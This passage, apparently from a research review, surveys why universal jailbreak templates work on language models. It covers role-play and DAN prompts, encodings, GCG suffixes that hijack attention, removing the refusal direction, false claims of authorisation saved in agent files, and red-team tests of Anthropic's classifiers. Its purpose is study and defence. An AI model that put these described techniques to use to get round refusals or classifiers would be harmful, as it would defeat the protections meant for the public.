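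An attacker can also learn on a different model without sending the target any training queries. Preferences that EXP3 learned on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 87% on the 27-billion-parameter version, two points lower than preferences learned on the larger model.

Besides querying the target model, PAIR has to run an attacker model and a judge for every request. A finished template needs no attacker model, and it needs a judge only if the attacker wants to check the answers automatically. But building a template is only worthwhile if it keeps working for long enough. If a developer blocks a SeqAR template after 20 requests, its maker has used about 120 queries per request, twice as many as PAIR, and has to start again.

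## Why one template can work for many requests: theory and measurements inside models

One fixed text can work on many requests only if refusals of different requests share a weakness. Researchers have looked for that weakness in how developers train models, in the range of answers a model can give, and in measurements of a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt.

### Two failures of safety training

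*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. (This Wei is not the Wei of the In-Context Attack.) The first, called competing objectives, is the conflict described earlier between following instructions and refusing harmful requests, with the added aim of continuing text plausibly. For example, a prompt can tell the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Training discourages the model from refusing such a harmless instruction, and a refusal rarely follows such a phrase in ordinary text.

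The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining text is much more varied than safety training text, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form, such as a text encoding, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Both explanations predict attacks that don't depend on the request. An instruction to begin the answer with a certain phrase is the same whether the request is about malware or fraud, and so is an encoding. But neither explanation predicts that one template will work on every request, because safety training may be stronger on some subjects than on others.

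Two controls on GPT-4 support the first explanation. Replacing the agreeable phrase with a plain greeting cut the ASR from 22% to 6%. Another method forbids words common in refusals, and reversing its rules cut the ASR from 25% to zero.

### Thirty methods and their union

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a control that sent the plain request, on 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They then tested the three best methods on 317 held-out requests that GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had both refused when asked plainly. They labelled every answer by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality.

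| Method | GPT-4, first 32 | GPT-4, held-out | Claude 1.3, first 32 | Claude 1.3, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six techniques combined | 94% | 93% | 81% | 87% |
| Four techniques combined | 69% | 86% | 84% | 89% |
| Role-play template shared online | 75% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| At least one method | 100% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

The last row is the union of 28 methods for the first 32 requests but only three for the held-out ones. On GPT-4, the best single method worked on 30 of the first 32 requests, so the other methods added two.

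These are some of the highest held-out success rates for any reusable method, but the two combined methods are not strictly templates, because they encode the request and so change its text as well as the text around it. They fit the looser definition by Huang, Li and Tang, because encoding a request is a simple procedure. The role-play prompt is a true template, and it worked on 86% of held-out requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude.

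Combining techniques worked on more requests than using them separately. One method joined the agreeable opening, the forbidden words and the encoding. On Claude, the three had ASRs of 0%, 16% and 38% separately, so together they covered at most 17 of the 32 requests. The combined method worked on 21, including at least four on which each technique had failed alone. Similarly, SeqAR's characters worked better in one template than in separate ones.

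Claude's complete resistance to role-play attacks probably came from training aimed at them, since it refused even a harmless request in that form. Other methods still worked on it. Wei and colleagues conclude that neither training against known attacks nor making models larger is enough to solve the problem. They could test their explanations only indirectly, because they had no access to either model's internals or training.

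### A statistical argument that jailbreaks must exist

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) try to prove that safety training can't prevent jailbreaks. They split each prompt into a concept c, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and the text around it, w, such as "Tell me how to". An attacker may change w but not c. A template is then a fixed w that an attacker reuses with many concepts.

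The argument rests on three main assumptions:

1. The concept determines which answers are possible, and the surrounding text changes only how likely each one is.
2. Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but does not remove them, and nearly all the model's possible answers still make sense.
3. By changing w, the attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards harmful answers by a distance of up to ε.

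A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of a harmful answer is at least p. An attacker would then need about 1/p queries, on average, to get a harmful answer.

Su and colleagues consider the whole range of models that training might produce. For a chosen harmful concept, they show that an attacker can jailbreak a model drawn from this range with probability at least

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

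Here n is the number of possible answers and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term a increases with the number of harmful answers, h:

a ≈ (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p))

The factor γ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region too safe for the attacker to escape, compared with an even spread over all possible outputs.

Suppose n = 10,001, h = 941 and p = 0.1, so a = −2. If γ = 1, an attacker with ε = 0.02 succeeds with probability at least 50%, and one with ε = 0.05 succeeds with probability at least 99.9%. But if γ = 1,000, the bound for ε = 0.05 falls below zero and guarantees nothing. With so many possible answers, even moderately successful safety training could make γ far larger than 1,000. The theorem therefore proves that jailbreaks are unavoidable only for models that training has not already made very safe.

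The theorem also doesn't show that a universal template exists, because it takes one concept at a time and the attacker chooses w after seeing the concept. If the chance of failure is at most 0.135% for each of 100 concepts, as in the example with ε = 0.05, then with probability at least 86.5% every concept has some text that works. Those could be 100 different texts, so the theorem supports only the weaker claim that every request has some prompt that works. To get a universal template, one would have to assume that a single w moves the model far enough for every concept, which is what needs to be proved.

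The paper's practical proposal applies to both kinds of attack. Ordinary safety training penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, and that version may give harmful answers. Su and colleagues instead measure the new model's distance from the earlier version's answers to a safer wording of the same prompt. On HarmBench, this lowered the ASR of templates shared online from 37% to 31%, and PAIR's from 52.5% to 48.5%. These modest gains are consistent with the theory but test it only weakly.

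### Suffixes made for one request

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured universality directly and then looked for its cause inside the model. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model, optimising each suffix for a single request. They tested every suffix on 741 requests, for a total of almost 900,000 prompts.

Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Searching for a suffix that works on one request can therefore produce, by accident, one that works on many others.

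The 1,200 suffixes come from only 300 searches, because the collection includes suffixes from intermediate steps. Of the 741 requests, 520 come from AdvBench, and its repetitiveness may raise the scores.

### Where the suffix acts

A chat model's input has the request first, then the suffix, then a few markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. The model writes its answer after these markers. Information can pass from one position to a later one only through attention, the part of the model that combines information from different tokens.

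Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention to the closing markers, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked attention to other parts.

The suffix must do more than make the model start with an agreeable phrase. When the researchers supplied that opening themselves and repeated the test, blocking the same path still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

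They also ran a test in the other direction, called patching, in which they paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request and copied the attention output at the closing markers from the successful run into the failed one. The jailbreak then worked in most cases, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix. The path to the closing markers is therefore necessary for the attack and usually sufficient.

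### The dominance score

To measure how strongly a suffix acts on the closing markers, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let Y be the total attention output at the last closing marker in one layer of the model, and let Yₛ be the part that comes from the suffix. Both are lists of numbers, or vectors. The score is

D = (Yₛ · Y) / (Y · Y)

The scores of all parts of the input add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request contributes (1, −1), and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75 and the request scores 0.25.

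GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. In some layers, the GCG suffixes accounted for almost all of the attention output and the request's contribution nearly vanished, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking.

Hijacking may explain why the subject of the request might stop mattering. If little information from the request reaches the point where the answer begins, the model has little basis there for refusing. It can still answer the right question because attention also carries information from the request directly to the words of the answer.

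### Dominance and universality

More universal suffixes hijacked more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance was 0.55 in the most informative layer, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62. The relationship also appeared when dominance was measured on one random request, or only on attempts the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of successful attacks.

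A correlation of 0.55 means dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranks. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, but many suffixes with similar dominance were less universal. Strong hijacking therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for high universality.

Two interventions by Ben-Tov and colleagues give better evidence of a causal link. In the first, they ran GCG on a single request with an added objective that favoured suffixes drawing more attention. In the second, a defence, they found the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the closing markers and cut them to a tenth of their size.

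| Model | Mean universality, ordinary GCG | Mean universality, rewarding attention | ASR before the defence | ASR with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60% | 24% |

The reward raised universality on all three models, though only slightly on Qwen. On Llama, 63% of the resulting single-request suffixes were more universal than a suffix optimised for ten requests at once. Ten single-request searches take about as much compute as one search over ten requests, so optimising for many requests at once isn't the only way to get a universal suffix.

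The defence cut the attack success rate by more than half on every model and lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most about two percentage points. The success rate before the defence is 60% in each case because the researchers built the test set that way. They also made all the suffixes against undefended models, so an attacker who optimised a suffix with the defence in place might do better, as happened with GCG and the In-Context Defense.

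### A shared direction for refusal

Hijacking explains how a suffix takes over the start of an answer, but not why the model then complies. One possible reason is that refusals of very different requests depend on the same internal signal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a signal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

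They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a direction r. With r scaled to length 1, they removed it from every activation x by computing

x′ = x − (x · r)r

The models then largely stopped refusing a separate set of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse more, and one refused to list the health benefits of yoga.

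Building this change permanently into a model is not a prompt-based jailbreak, but it is a useful comparison because it is the same for every request. Arditi and colleagues compared it with prompt-based attacks on 159 HarmBench requests:

| Method | What changes between requests | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the direction | Nothing | 79% | 84% | 23% |
| GCG, shared suffix | Nothing | 73% | 76% | 20% |
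| GCG, separate suffixes | The suffix | 80% | 84% | 35% |
| Templates shared online | Nothing | 28% | 32% | 0% |

On the Qwen models, one change to the model worked about as well as a separate suffix for each request. On Llama-2, the same change worked on 80% of requests without the model's standard safety instructions, but on only 23% with them. The researchers also found that GCG-style suffixes stop the refusal direction from spreading to later positions, which fits the hijacking result.

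If most refusals depend on one signal, a template only has to suppress that signal, whatever the request is about. The experiment edited the model directly, which is much more powerful than writing a prompt, so it doesn't show that a prompt can suppress the signal reliably.

### What different jailbreaks have in common

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared how different kinds of jailbreak change the activations of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each kind, they averaged the change across many requests and called the result a jailbreak vector.

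The vectors for different kinds of jailbreak pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. Ball and colleagues subtracted each vector from the model's activations during successful jailbreaks of all kinds. On average, fewer than 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, whichever vector they used. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57% to 71% working, so disrupting the model caused some of the effect but not most of it.

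One of the vectors came from GCG suffixes that the researchers had optimised separately for each request. Subtracting this vector stopped every jailbreak in the test, including the readable templates, on all three models where they tried it. This is the best evidence here that per-request search and templates exploit some of the same weaknesses.

The researchers also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request seem harmless to the model. Successful jailbreaks usually weakened the internal signal for harmfulness, but the size of the reduction didn't match the success rate. On Qwen 14B, for example, one role-play template had an ASR of 97% but weakened the signal relatively little.

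### Reasons to doubt a single mechanism

*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two results from 2025 that complicate this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

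*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including refusals of vague or impossible requests. The directions differed, though the safety-related ones were more alike than the full set. Changing a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features common to all refusals, plus others specific to each category. A template could exploit the shared core across subjects, but the category-specific features might make it fail on some requests.

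Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that each successful jailbreak needs its own explanation, because a strategy that works for violence may fail for cyberattacks. Their method, LOCA, looks for the smallest set of changes to a model's activations that makes the model refuse again. On a Llama model, LOCA needed six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed even after 20. This shows that explanations tailored to one jailbreak can be more precise. It doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because LOCA chooses changes separately for each jailbreak, and some of the same changes may recur.

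Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied transfer across models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests on 20 open models. They measured the similarity of two models by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together internally. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all highly similar models, and training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made transfer more likely.

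These results suggest that jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text in general, rather than quirks of one model's safety training. The results don't measure universality, because Angell and colleagues pooled all strategies and requests when they calculated how well jailbreaks transferred.

### Why some requests resist

Even if refusals share a mechanism, some requests may be much harder to jailbreak than others. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models these differences for Best-of-N jailbreaking, which varies the prompt at random on each try. The model is based on an idea from physics, in which a particle escapes a trap by crossing an energy barrier.

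For request b and variation a, the chance of a harmful answer is

P(b, a) = min(1, exp(−α(b) − η(b, a)/T))

The first barrier, α, depends only on the request. The second, η, is random and depends on the variation. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Averaging over variations gives each request an overall barrier E, and one try succeeds with probability e^(−E). Across requests, E follows roughly a normal distribution.

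Five fitted numbers describe all of this for one target model: the average and spread of α, the average and spread of a quantity that sets the typical size of η, and the correlation between α and that quantity. Biroli fitted them to the results of up to 100 variations per request and used them to predict the results of up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, these predictions were more accurate than those of earlier formulas.

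The spread of E matters as much as its average. The probabilities in this table follow from the fitted values for the two Qwen models:

| Request | Qwen2.5-3B, one try | Qwen2.5-3B, 100 tries | Qwen2.5-7B, one try | Qwen2.5-7B, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 4.6% | 99% | 1.2% | 71% |
| Two standard deviations harder | 1.5% | 79% | 0.04% | 4% |

On the 3B model, requests are fairly similar in difficulty, and 100 tries are usually enough even for a hard one. On the 7B model, a hard request takes roughly 2,750 tries on average. After many tries, nearly all the requests still unanswered are hard ones, so further progress is slow.

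The same reasoning suggests that a template could lower every request's barrier equally and still be far from universal, although Biroli did not apply the model to templates and excludes iterative attacks such as GCG and PAIR. If a template lowered every barrier by the same amount, bringing the average to zero, requests with a remaining barrier below ln 2 would succeed more than half the time. That would be about 90% of requests with the 3B model's spread of barriers, but only about 65% with the 7B model's.

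The model describes how requests differ but doesn't explain what makes a barrier high, and its fitted values depend on the judge. When people checked a sample of answers from the 3B model, they agreed with only 14% of the main judge's positive verdicts, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Under stricter labels, all 10,000 variations failed for up to 43 of the 400 requests. The formula still made good predictions, but the probabilities in the table overestimate how often answers are truly harmful. Most of the experiments also added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which a user of a chat service can't do.

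### Readable templates and larger models

The most detailed measurements come from unreadable suffixes on small models. Ben-Tov and colleagues did most of their analysis on a two-billion-parameter model with 20-token suffixes. A readable template may contain hundreds of words on both sides of the request, and its instructions may work through their meaning. Handwritten jailbreak instructions had much lower dominance scores than GCG suffixes, so they probably rely less on hijacking, and a defence against hijacking might do little against them.

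Ball and colleagues found that vectors from unreadable suffixes also stopped readable jailbreaks, which links the two. But the models they tested were easy to jailbreak. On Vicuna 13B, for instance, several of the readable templates had attack success rates above 80%. A mechanism that all jailbreaks share on such models may not be enough to get past stronger safety training.

Outside researchers can't run knockout or patching tests on closed commercial models, because the tests require access to activations. A template that suppresses refusal inside the main model may not get past a service's separate classifiers. Angell and colleagues recommend these external safeguards because developers can test and update them independently of the model.

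Size can also change which templates work. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the role-play template had an ASR of 97% on GPT-3.5 and 75% on GPT-4. The combined methods had a higher ASR on GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 usually couldn't read encoded requests. A template's universality on a small model can therefore overestimate or underestimate its universality on a larger one.

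## Prompts that people write and share

Ordinary users write many jailbreak templates and post them on forums, in chat groups and on prompt-sharing websites. Researchers have collected and tested these templates, and security companies have studied what attackers type into AI systems. Both sources show which prompts people use and how long they last, but neither is a random sample of what people try.

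### The "Do Anything Now" collection

The best-known shared template tells ChatGPT to play DAN ("do anything now"), a character with no rules to follow. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023 from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They classed 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' tags.

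These prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. Many of the prompts were variants of each other, so Shen and colleagues sorted them by similarity of wording into 131 families of prompts, which they call "communities". About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The larger ones circulated for 208 days on average and involved about 24 accounts each. The original DAN family circulated for 276 days.

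To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest families. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, from fraud and malware to legal advice. The researchers put every question into every prompt five times, making 107,250 queries per target model. They counted a response as a success only if it answered the question.

| Target model | Plain request | Mean of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
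|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 69% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 53% | 56% | 91% |
| ChatGLM | 60% | 68% | 97% |
| Vicuna | 48% | 66% | 95% |
| Dolly | 86% | 87% | 94% |

Five prompts had an ASR above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. This is strong evidence of universality for those versions of the models, because each prompt was tested on 390 questions across 13 subjects. Choosing the best of 55 prompts using the same questions inflates the best prompt's score a little, but the margin of error from the earlier formula is only about 10 points.

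However, GPT-3.5 answered many of the questions without a jailbreak prompt. It answered 97% of the plain requests about political lobbying, and the prompts lowered that to 90% on average. On the six subjects where plain requests succeeded less than 15% of the time, the average prompt raised the ASR from 9% to 60%. On the other seven, the ASR rose only from 69% to 76%. The best prompt scored at least 99% on all six of the harder subjects, so easy questions don't explain its success.

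Shared prompts worked much less often on other chatbots. *MasterKey* (2023) found that existing jailbreak prompts had an average ASR of 21% on GPT-3.5 but less than 1% on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. This may be partly because most shared prompts were written for ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, the largest website in Shen and colleagues' collection, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. Bard and Bing Chat may also have had filters that PaLM 2 lacked when Shen and colleagues queried it through Google's developer interface.

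### How quickly shared prompts stopped working

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families.

| Version | Plain request | Mean of 55 well-known prompts | Best of the 55 | Mean of 129 lesser-known prompts | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| June | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
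| November | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

By November, a well-known template worked much less often than a plain request, as Mazeika and colleagues also found. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as simple sums, into templates that had stopped working, the model still refused, so it was reacting to the template rather than the request. This supports the earlier suggestion that OpenAI had trained it to recognise known templates.

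The defence depended heavily on exact wording. Small automatic changes to the text raised the ASR of the best well-known prompt from 48% to as much as 86%. The idea behind a template can therefore keep working after a particular version of its text stops working. People kept one prompt in circulation online for 240 days, but it may not have worked for all of that time. Even so, at least one old public prompt still worked in 2026, as the next section describes.

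Lesser-known prompts held up slightly better in November, possibly because developers can also read public forums. Three of these prompts still had an attack success rate above 80%. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts because they feared detection, and one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

### Four universal prompts out of 448

Yu and colleagues gathered 448 jailbreak prompts from many of the same websites and forums, so their collection probably overlaps with Shen and colleagues'. Three researchers read the prompts and agreed on five categories:

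| Category | Prompts | Answers that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating another AI model | 218 | 27% |
| Role-play | 141 | 24% |
| Dictating the form of the answer | 42 | 20% |
| Mixed strategies | 37 | 29% |
| Disguising the purpose | 10 | 21% |

The percentages are averages over GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, based on the human grades described earlier. The 161 requests covered six subjects, and the subject mattered more than the category of prompt. For example, mixed strategies got answers to 40% of requests for misinformation but only 16% of requests for explicit content.

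Only four of the 448 prompts (0.9%) met Yu and colleagues' two cut-offs for universality across all requests and the three models. Two used mixed strategies, one used role-play and one simulated another AI model. Their scores are probably partly due to luck, because they were the best of so many prompts.

That is far fewer than Shen and colleagues' results would suggest, since 15 of their 55 prompts had an ASR above 95% on GPT-3.5. Their questions were often easy, which may explain part of the gap. The size of the families probably explains little of it, because the lesser-known prompts did almost as well on average in March. Differences between model versions could matter even more, as the November results show.

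### Which parts of a template matter

Yu and colleagues took the most successful of the four prompts and changed one part at a time. Renaming its characters made little difference. Removing either the description of the AI character as immoral or the instructions never to refuse cut the share of answered requests by almost half. Shortening those parts reduced it less. When the demand for detail was removed, the model answered nearly as often but less thoroughly.

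The general content of the instructions and how strongly the prompt emphasised them therefore mattered more than particular names. But the experiment tested only one prompt on one subject, misinformation, where jailbreaks worked best, so it doesn't show which parts help a template work across different subjects.

Both teams also checked whether longer prompts work better. Yu and colleagues found a weak but statistically significant correlation of 0.26 between length and success. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16, which was not significant. With only 55 prompts, they could easily have missed a weak relationship, so the two results don't conflict.

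### What people without expertise managed

Yu and colleagues also asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking and half as more expert, and half of each group could use ChatGPT for help. Participants could try as often as they liked.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking, which never worked, and small changes to the plain request didn't work either. Some novices never succeeded, but others came up with role-play and disguised purposes on their own. Their ideas were more varied than those of the experts, who mostly imitated known jailbreaks but did better overall. Several novices invented a new approach, presenting the request as a way to protect someone, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

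Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't need AI assistance to write jailbreaks. Some participants succeeded without help, which supports that view, but the study may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

The study is closer to per-request search than to a test of templates, because everyone worked on the same request and nobody tried the resulting prompts on other requests. The request was for misinformation, and people might do worse on harder subjects. In a follow-up, an automatic system rewrote 766 of the participants' failed prompts and got 729 of them to work on the same request within 100 tries.

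### Selection effects in shared prompts

People are more likely to share a prompt that has worked for them. Suppose half of all templates work on 10% of requests and the other half on 70%, for an average of 40%. Each author tries a template on one random request and posts it if it works. Out of 100 templates, the authors post five of the weaker ones and 35 of the stronger ones, and the average success rate of the posted templates is 62.5%. In general, if U is a template's universality, the average among posted templates is

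E[U²] / E[U]

which is never lower than the average among all templates, E[U]. Researchers can add to the effect. Yu and colleagues, for instance, left out prompts that forum users had voted down.

In practice the filter seems fairly weak. Most of the prompts that Yu and colleagues kept still failed most of the time, and commenters on the posts that Shen and colleagues studied often argued about whether a prompt worked. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread while others soon vanish, and their results partly support this. On GPT-3.5 in March 2023, 27% of the well-known prompts had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%, compared with 12% of the lesser-known ones, but the average ASRs of the two groups were only four points apart.

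A popular prompt is easier for developers to find and train against, so a test on a later model may understate how well the prompt worked when people first shared it.

### Later collections and ordinary conversations

Shared prompts did poorly in a more recent test. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025. They altered each one in 71 ways and sent the altered versions to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Overall, 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, and the rate ranged from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 45% got partial or ambiguous answers.

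The 2.0% is an average over every prompt and every alteration. Some alterations may have broken a working prompt, so the best single prompt could have done much better. The test also didn't put the same requests into each prompt, so it can't measure how well one prompt works across requests.

Collections of shared prompts also miss the prompts that people use but don't post. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found a wider range of jailbreak tactics in users' real conversations than in known sets of templates, including DAN. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) drew on 2.2 million conversations and found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chat. However, it counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic.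 That would include an exchange of insults and leave out a polite request for malware, so the finding is weak evidence about deliberate jailbreaks.

### Logs from attackers' machines

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers' machines. The logs came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, attackers said they had permission, for example by claiming to own the target system or to be taking part in a security competition, and the model often complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate techniques.

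Such claims of permission can be reused across a wide range of hacking tasks. They are plausible there because security professionals make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons. They would be much less plausible for a request about chemical weapons, and these logs don't show whether they would work there.

The closest thing to a template was a standing claim of authorisation. Some attackers saved one in files that the AI system reads in every session, so it applied to every new request. Talos considers this more durable than arguing over each prompt, but reports no success rate for it. The approach didn't always work. One attacker gave an AI agent a permanent identity as a criminal hacker, but the model still resisted, and the attacker switched to an uncensored model.

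Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection, though its cases include several refusals. One model declined to build a form for stealing passwords, and another supplied a basic version of an attack tool before repeatedly resisting further work on it. Without a count of all requests and refusals, the logs can't show how often claims of permission succeed.

The logs are not a random sample of attackers either. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had accidentally exposed them online. Attackers that careless may also put less effort into their prompts, and more careful ones may use methods that Talos never saw. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico*, based on data from the infrastructure behind one hacking campaign, did find jailbreak attempts and prompts that had been reworked repeatedly.

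AI companies can watch for misuse on their own services, including misuse by attackers whose logs are never exposed. Google reported in November 2025 that attackers were falsely claiming to be students or researchers, similar to the false claims in the Talos logs. Computer Weekly described a "handful" of cases from an earlier Google report in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreak prompts on Gemini. In one case, according to Fortune (2025), a group tried several such prompts to get code for an attack that floods a website with traffic. Google said its safeguards had restricted such content, but it could report only the attempts it had noticed.

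## Tests of deployed systems

AI companies and outside evaluators who test commercial models usually look for universal jailbreaks rather than jailbreaks that work on a single request. They attack the whole product, including any classifiers used with the model.

### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument that a jailbreak would greatly help an untrained person make a chemical or biological weapon only if it worked reliably on nearly every question and produced detailed, accurate answers. The reasoning is that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that person would need help with most of them and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

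The share of questions a jailbreak works on matters so much because the chance of getting help with every step of a task falls as the number of steps grows. If a jailbreak has an independent chance p of helping with each of N steps, its chance of helping with all of them is pᴺ. For ten steps, that is 0.6% when p is 60%, 35% when p is 90% and 90% when p is 99%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which also gives some credit for partial answers, and call it illustrative. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker may find some of the missing information elsewhere.

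Per-request search could also cover every step, but each failed attempt would give the company another chance to notice.

The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where one answer can do serious damage.

### The first test of Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. To build them, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes examples of both, and the researchers add variations, such as translations and known jailbreak techniques, then train the classifiers on the results. The output classifier updates its score after every token and can stop an answer partway through.

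Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by these classifiers, and about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). All participants had the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten. An answer counted if its score on a checklist of key facts was at least half the average score of answers from a model without safeguards.

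None of the 113 reports participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Only four reports got an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

Requiring a jailbreak to work on all ten questions is a demanding criterion. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of such questions would still fail at least one of the ten about two-thirds of the time. Some of the nine best reports may even have met the 75% cut-off that Timm and colleagues use. However, Sharma and colleagues count any consistent prompting strategy as a jailbreak, even an automated one, so the text could change from question to question. The failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore applies to more than fixed templates.

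One report did seem to succeed on every question, until Anthropic traced it to a software error that let participants see up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier had worked, but an attacker who found the same error in a commercial product would still have seen the answers.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards in place:

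| Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of these prompts failed even on the model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, and so no longer received the harmful answer.

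The classifiers that provided this protection also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An improved version for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it cut the ASR from 86% to 4.4%, and no single text transformation got answers to all ten questions.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

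Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline, because the participant had to change it substantially for some questions and supply part of the answer to the last one. The other two didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. All four participants found some prompt that worked for each question, but only one clearly found a single method that worked for all of them. For someone trying to build a weapon, a universal method would mainly save effort.

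Two features of the demonstration made success easier than it would be in practice. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas on a commercial service it could have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them.

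### Later versions of the classifiers

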